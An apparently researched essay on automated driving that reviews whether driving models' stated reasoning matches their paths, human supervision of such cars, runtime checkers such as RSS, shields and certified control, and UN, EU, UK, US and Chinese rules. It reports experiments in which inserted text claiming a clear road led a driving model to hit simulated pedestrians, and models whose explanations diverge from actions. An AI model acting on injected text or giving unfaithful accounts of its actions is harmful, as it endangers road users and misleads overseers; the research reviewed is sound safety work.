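Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, had people judge 150 pairs of texts and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. A text counted as reliable if it fitted the scene, proposed something safe and made sense. A third of the texts failed, mostly because they misdescribed the scene, for instance by placing a vehicle from the next lane directly ahead. Texts about keeping the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but texts about changing lanes in only 16 of 42. The path followed 74 of the 100 reliable texts. A person reading the text would therefore have got a sound and accurate account of the planned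 manoeuvre in about half of all cases.

In rare situations, agreement appears to be lower still. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* tested ten models on scenes such as roadworks, accidents and bad weather. The path included every action described in the text in 3 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The figure was 16 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5 and 14 per cent for its successor, which planned the best paths of the ten. These figures are much lower than the 74 per cent reported by Yu and colleagues, partly because this test required all the steering and acceleration actions to match and did not first exclude unreliable texts. When text and path disagreed, the text usually described the better action.

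### Agreement without influence

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) show that agreement between a model's text and its driving can be misleading. They tested a model called ORION in the driving simulator that had supplied its training data. Its text matched its changes of speed in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. The researchers then took a passage that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. The distance the model planned to cover in three seconds fell by only 0.44 metres on average.

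The text affected the car's speed, but not through its meaning. When the researchers shuffled the words into nonsense, the distance still fell by almost the same amount, 0.43 metres. When they replaced the passage with the word "depicts", repeated, it fell by 0.85 metres.

Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, slowed down when Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead on an empty road, and after 5.9 seconds it had covered 20 metres less than usual. They then put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text describing the road as clear. The model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, although it always stopped without the inserted text. It never hit a stopped car, which fills much more of the image. The simulator looked unlike the footage NVIDIA had trained the model on, so the model probably relied on the text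 more than it would on a real road.

Developers therefore face a trade-off. The text explains little unless the path depends on it, but that dependence means a mistake in the text can cause a crash.

*Lost in Fog* (2026) applied eight kinds of disturbance to the camera images given to Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that states a reason for its path. The path shifted by 21.8 metres on average when the stated reason changed, and by 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. A changed reason is therefore a useful warning, but an unchanged one does not guarantee that the path is safe. *Seeing Is Not Steering* cites evidence that small changes to the image can alter this model's path enough to cause a collision without changing its stated reason.

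A model can also answer questions about causes correctly without driving accordingly. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, compared with about 46 per cent for guessing, and four did worse than chance. Models that gave better answers were no better at changing the car's path appropriately.

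*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) argues that if a car's stated reasoning is disconnected from the path it plans, people cannot reliably use that reasoning to judge whether the car is safe. This is right for engineers and investigators, who need to know what caused the car's behavior, but less clearly so for passengers. If the car says "turning left" and then turns left nine times out of ten, the words help a passenger anticipate the turn even if they had no influence on it. But the words may not match the car's actions in unusual situations, when a supervisor would most need them to.

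### Do explanations help the people in the car?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it, and in a car it can distract the driver. *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) points out that explainability can improve or harm other qualities of a system.

Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, cite two findings that explanations can burden people. Avetisyan and colleagues found that people trusted the car most when it explained how the objects it detected affected its behaviour, but these explanations also increased their mental workload. Kim and colleagues found that drivers preferred to get explanations only in critical situations, because constant explanations were tiring and disruptive.

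Both findings concern trust, preference and effort, and neither shows that drivers with explanations take over sooner or catch more of the car's mistakes. Higher trust can be harmful if the car is not reliable enough to justify it. When ORION was close to a red light and its text mentioned the light, the text gave the right colour only 54 per cent of the time. A driver who relied on such text would be worse off than one who looked at the light.

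Explanations are also hard to time. Rakotonirainy and colleagues give the example of a car that slows down for a pedestrian. An explanation is redundant if the driver has already seen the pedestrian, but otherwise it may prevent the driver from overriding the car at the wrong moment. They propose tracking the driver's gaze and explaining only what the driver has missed. This would reduce the number of messages, but a driver can look straight at something, such as a mattress on a motorway, without understanding what it is. The software may not be able to explain it either, because it can brake for an object that it cannot identify.

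Developers also tend to decide for themselves what an explanation should contain. Rakotonirainy and colleagues report that a review of 59 studies found little user involvement and few explanations tailored to the driving situation. They are now analysing how 37 experienced drivers, including instructors, describe their decisions. The first results suggest that experts' explanations vary with the situation, but the researchers have not yet tested explanations based on these patterns with passengers.

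### Four conditions for effective supervision

A supervisor needs more than understanding. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that the main purpose of human oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a supervisor is effective only if four conditions hold. They also list things that typically support or undermine each condition, some of which are as follows:

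| Condition | What it means | Supported by | Undermined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The supervisor can change what the system does or what results from it | working controls, training | time pressure |
| Epistemic access | The supervisor knows enough about the danger and how to avert it | explanations, training, a selection of cases to review | exhaustion, excessive reliance on the system, time pressure |
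| Self-control | The supervisor can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | a well-designed job, training | exhaustion, excessive reliance on the system |
| Fitting intentions | The supervisor wants to reduce the risk | motivation, training | conflicting duties, exhaustion |

Explanations appear in only one row of the table. Even a perfect explanation of what the network is about to do does not help a supervisor who has no time to act, has stopped paying attention or does not want to intervene.

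Sterz and colleagues add that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for averting the risk. Legal responsibility follows different rules. If a company appoints a supervisor who cannot meet these conditions, it is unfair to put all the moral blame for a crash on that person.

### The driver of an assisted car

A driver using an assistance system has a steering wheel and pedals, but causal power also depends on having time to use them. In more than half of the Tesla frontal crashes that NHTSA could assess, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact. At 70 mph, a car covers about 156 metres in five seconds and needs about 70 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. This leaves the driver about 86 metres, or less than three seconds, to notice a stationary hazard, realise that the car will not stop and press the brake.

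An attentive driver can do that, but not one who has been looking at a phone for three seconds. A written explanation would hardly help either driver. Reading 12 words takes about three seconds at an ordinary pace, so a sentence explaining the danger would use up all the time available. A warning sound or vibration is quicker, but the software can give one only if it has recognised the problem.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between handover, where a person takes over because the system has failed or reached its limits, and error detection, where the person has to find the system's mistakes. Level 3 cars rely on handover, which they request. Level 2 cars also require error detection, since the car may steer towards a barrier without warning.

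Errors become harder to catch as the system improves. If the software needs correcting once every 1,000 miles, someone who drives an hour a day at 30 mph will see about one mistake a month. Sterz and colleagues describe how people supervising a reliable system turn to other tasks, which is reasonable at first, and then become careless because nothing bad happens. Explanations do little to prevent this and could make it worse, because a long series of sensible explanations gives the driver another reason to relax.

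NHTSA's figures do not measure how often drivers fail in this way, because they cover only crashes. Nobody reports cases where a driver noticed a mistake in time and corrected it.

### The test driver

A test driver has the same controls, but also has an employer who can provide training, limit shifts and check that the driver is watching the road. These measures support self-control and fitting intentions, while explanations do little for either. Without effective checks, a test driver may stop watching the road, as the Uber operator in Tempe did while watching a video.

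Test drivers also have conflicting duties. The longer they wait to brake in a difficult situation, the more the company may learn about the software, but the less time they have to prevent a crash. An employer can reduce this conflict by making clear that nobody will criticise an unnecessary intervention, and engineers can later simulate what the car would have done without it.

An explanation could help here. A display of the objects the car has detected and their predicted paths might have shown an attentive operator that Uber's software was losing track of a pedestrian. But reading the display takes the operator's eyes off the road, so a second person in the car could watch it instead.

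### The remote assistant

A remote assistant does not have to watch one car continuously if the software sends an alert when its confidence is low. This avoids much of the boredom that Sterz and colleagues expect in people who oversee a whole fleet, whose attention may wander however hard they try. But the assistant sees only the cases the software selects. If a network is highly confident in a wrong decision, as often happens in unfamiliar situations, the assistant gets no alert.

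Sterz and colleagues describe one way to select cases for a person to decide. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, this made the joint decisions more accurate. A robotaxi could use the method for a stationary bus, with "loading children" and "parked" as the possible answers. But developers would have to set the probability using past examples, and it might not hold for kinds of buses or streets missing from those examples.

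The person may also choose wrongly, as the remote assistant in Austin did when asked about the school bus. That assistant had causal power, since the car would have stayed where it was without an answer. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can introduce its own errors, and want it to reduce both the system's mistakes and its supervisors' mistakes. An explanation, such as an image with the stop arms and flashing lights marked, might have helped in Austin. So might a rule requiring two people to agree before a car passes a possible school bus.

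Workload can cause mistakes too. If cars rarely request help, assistants get little practice. If many cars request it at once, as could happen when a power cut disables a city's traffic lights, assistants have only a few seconds for each request. Explanations that make a scene quicker to grasp would help with this overload, but only more staff or fewer cars would solve it.

Explanations may also affect motivation somewhat. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave groups of three people 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 exam answers. Many participants tried to check every answer, which left about 15 seconds for each, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes, and wanted to understand how it reached its decisions and to feel that they were contributing. Marking exams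 is very different from assisting cars remotely, and the study covered experiences and wishes, not accuracy. Still, a remote assistant who understands why the software needs help may find the work more meaningful than one who answers a series of yes-or-no questions.

### Supervision after the drive

Gaube and colleagues also describe systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many decisions and then change the system. Explanations are better suited to this kind of oversight because the engineers do not have to act within seconds. They can compare a heat map with a counterfactual, repeat the test on other scenes and discard an explanation that fails. Waymo's engineers were doing this kind of work when they traced the school bus incidents to a software release. Because those incidents prompted the investigation, it could prevent only later ones.

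## Can a separate checker make the network's driving safe?

Unlike a review after the drive, a checker can intervene in time to protect the people in the car. The network proposes an action, and the checker, a smaller program, accepts it, replaces it with a safer one or stops the car. If no unsafe action can get past the checker, engineers need to prove only that the checker works. The network can then be as large and opaque as they like, and they can retrain it without repeating the proof.

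Aircraft already use this design. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex, highly optimised flight controller and a second one, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier, simpler design. The general form is called the Simplex architecture. Engineers work out the region of states from which the simple controller can always bring the system back to safety, and that controller takes over at the region's edge. For a car approaching a stationary lorry, the edge is the last point at which braking will still stop it in time.

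The checker has to be small because proving software correct takes a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Its proof took 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years.

### A rule for keeping a safe distance

A checker for traffic needs a definition of a safe action that allows for what other drivers might do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents one such definition, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It was developed at Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to car makers. RSS starts from the legal duty to take reasonable care and expresses five common-sense rules as mathematics. A car must not run into the one ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is poor, and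 it must avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

For the rule about the car ahead, the worst case is that the leading car suddenly brakes hard while the following car is still accelerating. The minimum safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the following and leading cars, ρ is the follower's response time, a is the most it accelerates during that time, b is the least it brakes afterwards, and B is the hardest the leading car brakes.

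Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The follower covers 10.25 metres before it starts to brake. By then it is moving at 21 metres per second, so it needs another 21²/8, or 55.125, metres to stop. The leading car stops in 20²/16, or 25, metres. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres, which the cars cover in about two seconds at their initial speed.

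While the gap is at least this large, the follower may accelerate or brake freely, within the limits of the car. Once the gap becomes too small, the follower has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

The proof works by induction. Two cars must get too close before they can collide, and "too close" is defined so that there is still enough room for the required braking when they first reach that point. The cars therefore do not collide before the gap is safe again, and the same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small, so the proof covers a drive of any length. When several cars are nearby, the program calculates a limit for each and applies the strictest, so it does not have to check every combination of their movements.

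The rule guarantees that the follower never hits the leading car, provided that the leading car never reverses or brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared. The follower must also respond and brake as assumed, and its sensors and software must measure the gap and speeds correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that nobody collides on a multi-lane road if every driver follows the corresponding rules for movement along and across the road.

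RSS cannot stop other drivers from hitting the car. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway may be unable to escape another car that swerves into it, and it could avoid such positions only by not driving. RSS is therefore meant only to ensure that the car never causes an accident.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as more a way to break safety down into concrete, checkable conditions than a method of driving. The conditions apply to any planner, whether a neural network or hand-written code.

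### When other drivers break the assumptions

Suppose the leading car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8. It stops in 20 metres, and a follower that does only what the rule requires hits it at about 6 metres per second (14 mph). If the leading car hits a wall and stops instantly, the follower hits it at about 14 metres per second (32 mph). The follower could avoid the first crash by braking at 4.4 metres per second squared instead of 4, and the second by braking at 7.3, which is possible on a dry road but not on ice.

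Developers can remove this risk by assuming that the leading car might stop instantly at any time, which increases the safe distance to 65.4 metres. If cars are 5 metres long and all keep the minimum distance, a lane's capacity at this speed falls from about 1,590 cars an hour to about 1,020. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such caution does not allow traffic to flow normally, and propose that regulators set the parameters. Developers can calculate the effects of a choice of B, but not how much risk people should accept to allow more traffic.

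### Shields computed from a game

People wrote the RSS rules by hand, but a program can also compute a checker, called a shield, from a specification and a model of the surroundings. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shielding as monitoring a policy at run time and overriding its actions if necessary, while treating the policy as a black box.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the shield by solving a game between the car and its surroundings. The method first marks every crash as a lost position, then repeatedly marks any position from which the surroundings can force a loss, until it finds no more. For a car heading towards a cliff, the lost positions begin well before the edge, at the point where it is too late to brake. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a lost position. The shield can either give the network a list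 of allowed actions or replace an unsafe action after the network has chosen it.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested this on a network learning to drive clockwise around a block in a simulation. They computed the shield in two seconds. The car never crashed with the shield and the network learned faster, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Hitting a wall was the only danger in this simulation, and the shield needed only data on which sides of the car were close to one.

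A game is a poor model when chance matters, because it treats every possible event as something an opponent will do. On the slippery Racetrack, any action can fail, so a shield of this kind would forbid nearly all driving. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compute risks from an MDP. Let r(a) be the lowest probability of a crash that is still achievable after action a, and let r* be this probability for the safest action. The shield allows a if

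δ · r(a) ≤ r*,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the shield is. If r* is 0.1 per cent and δ is 0.5, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 0.2 per cent. A δ of 1 leaves only the safest actions, and a δ of 0 blocks nothing.

The model needs to include only what matters for safety. A taxi's shield needs the positions of other cars but not the list of passengers to collect. In experiments by Jansen and colleagues with Pac-Man and warehouse robots, leaving out everything else made the models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller. The shielded learners committed fewer safety violations and performed better.

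### Small risks that add up

A shield that checks each action separately does not limit the risk of a whole drive. Suppose it allows any action that adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a crash. If the network takes such an action ten times a second, the probability of a crash can reach 63 per cent in 100 seconds.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both keep the total risk within a chosen limit and leave every sufficiently safe policy unchanged. Suppose chance sends a car left or right with equal probability. Each side offers a safe action and one that always ends in a crash, and the permitted crash probability is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal action on only one side, whichever it is, meets the limit, but a policy that takes it on both sides always crashes. When the car is on the left,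 the shield has no information about what the network would have done on the right. Blocking the fatal action on either side interferes with a policy that meets the limit, while allowing it on both sides lets through the policy that always crashes.

Shields therefore have to give up some freedom or some safety. Heck and colleagues designed shields that start with only the safest actions and add others as long as every policy they then allow stays within the limit. In one test, a simulated delivery drone followed a policy that ignored safety, and the limit was a 20 per cent probability of a crash:

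| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed extra risk per action | 24.0% | 100% |
| New design, extended after each run | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| New design, built from recorded runs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The shield with a fixed allowance had no effect here, while the strictest one blocked four out of five actions. The new designs stayed within the limit and blocked far fewer. Even the slowest shield checked about 700 actions a second on one processor core, which would be fast enough for a car. However, the largest model had only about 87,000 states, and none included road traffic.

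A shield can also cause new problems. *ShieldNN* (2020) reports that its shield almost eliminated a simulated car's collisions with obstacles, but that steering away from them made the car more likely to hit the side of the road, which the shield did not guard against. In a lane-keeping test in *Safety through Permissibility* (2024), a network trained with one type of shield drove riskily, apparently because it had come to rely on the shield instead of learning the consequences of its actions. Such a network would be dangerous if the shield failed.

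Some of the lost speed is avoidable. In a car-following test in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), the policy with the most conservative shield slowed down first, but a less restricted policy closed the gap faster, braked later and still avoided a crash.

### Evidence that the path is clear

RSS and shields need data on where other road users are. If the checker gets this data from the network's perception software, the checker also misses any pedestrian that the software misses. If the checker has its own perception, it may become too complex to verify.

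Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional checker for a car cannot be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive at once. A tolerant checker intervenes only when it needs to, and a sensitive one prevents collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions. For example, a simple lidar checker could stop the car when 10 per cent of the readings show something close. Snowflakes might trigger it on an empty road, and it could still miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer of the beams. Raising the threshold to 90 per cent would make it miss far more obstacles. A program that distinguishes snow from obstacles avoids both mistakes but is harder to verify. The automatic emergency braking in many ordinary cars isn't sensitive enough, because it may brake too late. RSS can be tolerant and sensitive but is unlikely to be verifiable, since it depends on the car's full perception system.

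Their alternative, certified control, makes use of the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. To continue driving, the main system must give the checker a certificate, a selection of lidar readings showing that the path is clear. Each reading shows that a laser beam travelled unobstructed as far as the point where it was reflected. The lidar unit signs its readings cryptographically, so the main system can choose among them but cannot invent any. The checker then tests three things:

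1. Every reading is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
2. The readings extend across the whole width and height of the lane.
3. The gaps between neighbouring readings are smaller than a set size.

If the largest permitted gaps are 10 centimetres wide and 20 centimetres high, any obstacle both wider and taller than that would have blocked at least one of the beams. The main system can leave out snowflakes, but if it also leaves out a real obstacle, the readings will have too large a gap and the checker will refuse the certificate.

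Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using falling confetti as snow. The checker accepted the certificate when the path was clear. They then altered the main system so that it classified plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, as snow. The checker detected the gap and stopped the car. It had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the main system and its libraries, and the researchers proved by hand that it meets its specification.

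These demonstrations did not measure how often the checker is wrong. The lidar version did not yet include the signatures. It can miss a tall, very thin object, and it cannot distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size.

The researchers also built a checker for lane markings and ran it on recordings from openpilot, a driver-assistance program. The checker tests whether the proposed lane lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. It caught several errors, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. It failed when queuing cars hid the lines or the paint had faded. The researchers had not verified this checker, and they considered it too slow for a production car because each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop.

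A camera checker could still be useful. Jackson and colleagues tested one on an image from a Tesla that had nearly driven into a concrete barrier, probably because its software mistook sunlight reflected along the barrier for a lane line. The checker rejected the proposed lane lines.

### False alarms and unsafe stops

Even a very low rate of false alarms causes a lot of needless braking. If a checker examines ten actions a second and wrongly rejects one in a million, each car brakes without cause about once in every 28 hours of driving. With 3,000 cars on the road, this happens more than 100 times an hour. False alarms also tempt developers to weaken the checker. Uber, for instance, delayed emergency braking by a second partly for this reason.

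Stopping is not always safe. A car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and a fleet that stops whenever traffic lights fail can block a city. Jackson and colleagues concede that certified control may stop a car on a clear road merely because a bug prevented the main system from producing a certificate. They consider this reasonable in general, but a problem where the intervention is risky. They mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost after a software error shut down its guidance system, though it is uncertain whether the flight would have succeeded had the system ignored the error. A checker that chooses between stopping, pulling over and driving on has to take much more about the road into account, which makes it harder to verify.

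A checker also enforces only the rules it has. One that looked only for collisions would have let Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses, because the cars hit nobody. Similarly, a rule about safe following distance would not stop a car from entering a flooded road.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye propose protecting the checker against perception errors by having at least two independent subsystems, with different sensors, detect every object. If each subsystem fails about once in 30,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Developers can test a rate of one failure in 30,000 hours with about 90,000 hours of data, and the Mobileye researchers estimate that around 100,000 hours would be enough for their design. However, as with software written by separate teams, this result depends on the failures being independent.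 Heavy snow can impair both a camera and a lidar unit, even though they work on different physical principles.

### Separate modules or one network

Whether a checker is useful is part of a wider dispute over how to build automated cars. Developers of modular systems separate perception, prediction and planning, and use explicit rules for at least some decisions. Supporters of end-to-end driving want one trained system to do as much as possible.

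Mobileye's researchers argued for explicit rules in 2017, writing that "if an autonomous vehicle kills someone, we need to know the reason". They said that systems developed through data alone lack transparency, and that any change to the planning software makes the record of miles already driven unreliable as evidence. Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the dangers of end-to-end learning "are clear", because the car may behave unpredictably in situations outside its training data.

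Waymo's position in 2025 and 2026 was less strict, since it trained its networks as one chain and rejected only "pure" end-to-end driving.

Naumann and colleagues at NVIDIA objected in 2025 that traditional designs lose information between modules. For example, a perception module might pass on a pedestrian's position and speed but not that she is looking at her phone, which the planner could have used. Engineers could add that detail to the module's output, but they would have to anticipate the need for it. Tesla has gone furthest in moving away from such designs, if reports that it switched from hand-written code to networks are correct.

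The dispute is about both driving quality and evidence. The end-to-end side has the stronger case on driving quality, because nobody can write rules for every relevant detail of a street. But the NVIDIA argument concerns how a system finds a good action, and does not show that checking the action afterwards is unnecessary. A shield treats the policy as a black box, so it can in principle check an end-to-end network as easily as a modular one. The shield still needs a description of the traffic, which a purely end-to-end network does not provide, so the developer has to add a second perception system or train the network to output objects and lanes as well.

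Waymo's cars use this kind of hybrid, in which the networks output explicit objects and separate software checks each path. Their crash record is good evidence for the combination, but it doesn't show how much the checker contributes, because Waymo has no comparable fleet without one. The record also doesn't settle the dispute with Tesla, because Tesla's robotaxis have driven too few miles without supervision for a comparison.

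Driver-assistance cars can also combine the two approaches by having a network steer while a separate emergency braking system checks for obstacles ahead. The braking system can work without analysing the network, but each system must leave the other enough control to work. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving partly because the brakes could not rank competing commands from the two systems.

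## What do laws and safety standards require?

Lawmakers have mostly stayed out of the dispute between modular and end-to-end designs. The automated driving rules that a United Nations forum approved in June 2026 do not mandate any specific technology, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley. The manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its car is acceptably safe for a stated use. This approach suits neural networks because it does not require code that people can read. It also leaves much to the judgement of the people who write and review the argument.

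### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, passed the same requirements for automated driving systems under two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea, they form a binding UN Regulation, and each country that applies it accepts the others' approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to a 1998 agreement, under which the requirements are a global technical regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the global regulation as a non-binding template for national rules.

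The binding version was not yet in force in December. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 Agreement of the draft on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object. More than half of the members voted in June, all in favour, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The Regulation will therefore probably apply from the end of January 2027.

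The rules cover cars at level 3 and above. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, which is a set of fixed procedures for finding and handling hazards throughout the product's life. Independent auditors check these procedures. The manufacturer must also test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulator is credible. An authority reviews the resulting safety case and may demand demonstrations or further tests. Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them and report safety-relevant events, and each car must carry a data recorder. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

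The performance requirements in the draft UN text are qualitative. One reads "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has the same aim but also defines distances and braking rates that a program can check. The UN text sets no such numbers, so anyone who wanted to prove compliance would have to supply them first.

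Under perspicuity, the draft required the car to give immediate feedback when someone tries to switch on automated driving, and the manufacturer to supply information for interpreting the recorded data. These requirements help people see what the car did, but not why a network chose an action.

Driver assistance falls under a separate UN regulation, in force since September 2024. Under its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, drivers "always remain responsible" and must constantly monitor the road. The same network can therefore fall under either regulation, depending on whether the driver has to watch the road.

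### The careful driver as a yardstick

The UN rules require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance under which manufacturers explain how they apply this concept, and no method is presumed better than another.

How a manufacturer models a careful human driver can decide whether its car appears better than human. Suppose a child steps into the road 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour, and that every driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who responds within half a second stops after about 9 metres. One who needs a full second hits the child at about 24 kilometres per hour. But a driver who has already slowed to 20 kilometres per hour because children are about stops after less than 8 metres, even with the slower response. A manufacturer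 that models the careful driver as one who doesn't slow down beforehand and needs a full second to respond could present a collision at 20 kilometres per hour as better than human, even though the driver who slowed down would not have hit the child.

### The European Union

The EU had rules for driverless cars before the UN did. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before anyone may sell it. It covers driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves in car parks. The European Commission has since amended it, and the latest version dates from March 2026.

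In the original wording, a risk is unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. This standard is lower than that of a careful driver, because ordinary traffic includes careless drivers. Koopman's objection to averages also applies, because the standard concerns overall risk.

The manufacturer must describe the software architecture and the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined". For conventional software, the manufacturer would provide a design document, but for a trained network it could provide little more than a description of the training. The manufacturer must also document its test scenarios and assign an identification number to the software relevant to approval. The number helps an authority tell the version it approved from a later one.

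The regulation permits limited human oversight. A person in the car or at a remote site may confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary car proposes, but may not drive the car. The remote assistant in Austin who misjudged the school bus had much the same role.

So far the EU has approved complete driverless vehicles only in small series, which for passenger cars means at most 1,500 of each type per year. The Commission considers it appropriate to lift this limit, starting with cars that park themselves, according to the recitals of an amendment posted on Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law.

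Almost none of the EU's AI Act of 2024 applies directly to autonomous cars. Article 2 exempts products under vehicle type-approval law, although a network that steers a car is a safety component and would otherwise count as high-risk. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust, keep logs, come with clear information for users, and allow effective human oversight. For vehicles, Articles 107 and 109 only oblige the Commission to take these requirements "into account" when it writes new rules, including future versions of Regulation 2022/1426. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions does not help a crash victim either, because it applies to a separate list of uses such as credit scoring and recruitment.

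### Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles under which self-driving cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and road safety as a whole will improve. The quoted phrase closely follows the test for careless driving in British law, so the standard is what the law already expects of people rather than how they drive on average.

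Some of the Act's duties concern perspicuity. If a car may need a person to take over, it must alert them in good time and in a way they can perceive. Companies may not market driver assistance in a way that makes people think the car drives itself.

On verifiability, the Act requires the company responsible for a car to give the authorities safety information, and makes it a crime to falsify or withhold it. This provision addresses conduct like Cruise's omission of the dragging. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes, not to assign blame. The government plans to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027 and is using a permit scheme for pilots before then.

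### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. The law requires these standards to be specific and objective, and such standards are easier to write for brakes than for judgement in traffic. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force.

NHTSA asked for comments on the UN draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), but Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not adopt the text. In July the agency began collecting views on new voluntary guidance, possibly with chapters on safety cases and work zones. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will accept comments until July 2027, so even the guidance may not appear soon. Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026 to expand NHTSA's authority and replace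 differing state rules with a federal framework.

The main federal duty specific to automated driving is to report crashes. Under a standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and revised in 2025, companies must report the most serious crashes, such as those in which someone died or went to hospital, within five days. These reports make some claims about past safety checkable, but only after the cars are on the road and only if the company also discloses its mileage.

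In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test driverless cars and another to deploy them, and it must certify that the cars are designed to obey traffic law. The cars must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The company must also give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with the car, which provides a modest form of perspicuity for people other than its passengers. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks traffic law. The department's main power is to suspend or restrict the company's permit.

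### China

China has made the UN template binding law and added more detail. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its mandatory standard for level 3 and 4 cars, GB 44721, was published on 30 July 2026. It applies to new models from July 2027 and to all models from July 2028. If the person in a level 3 car does not take over when asked, the car must bring itself to a state of minimal risk and must be able to change lanes to do so.

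Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the national rules also strengthen user training and information to prevent misuse. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), on the Chinese state portal China.org.cn, mentions standardised test scenarios. Such scenarios make results easier to compare between manufacturers than a safety case does. However, developers can train a network on the published scenarios, and it may then do worse on a slightly different road.

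The requirements compare as follows:

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Dependability | Perspicuity | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation, expected in force from January 2027 | at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | feedback to users, help in reading recorded data | audits, safety case, recorder, reports from service |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, in force | overall risk no higher than with manual driving | description of the software and its logic | approval before sale, documented scenarios, reports from service |
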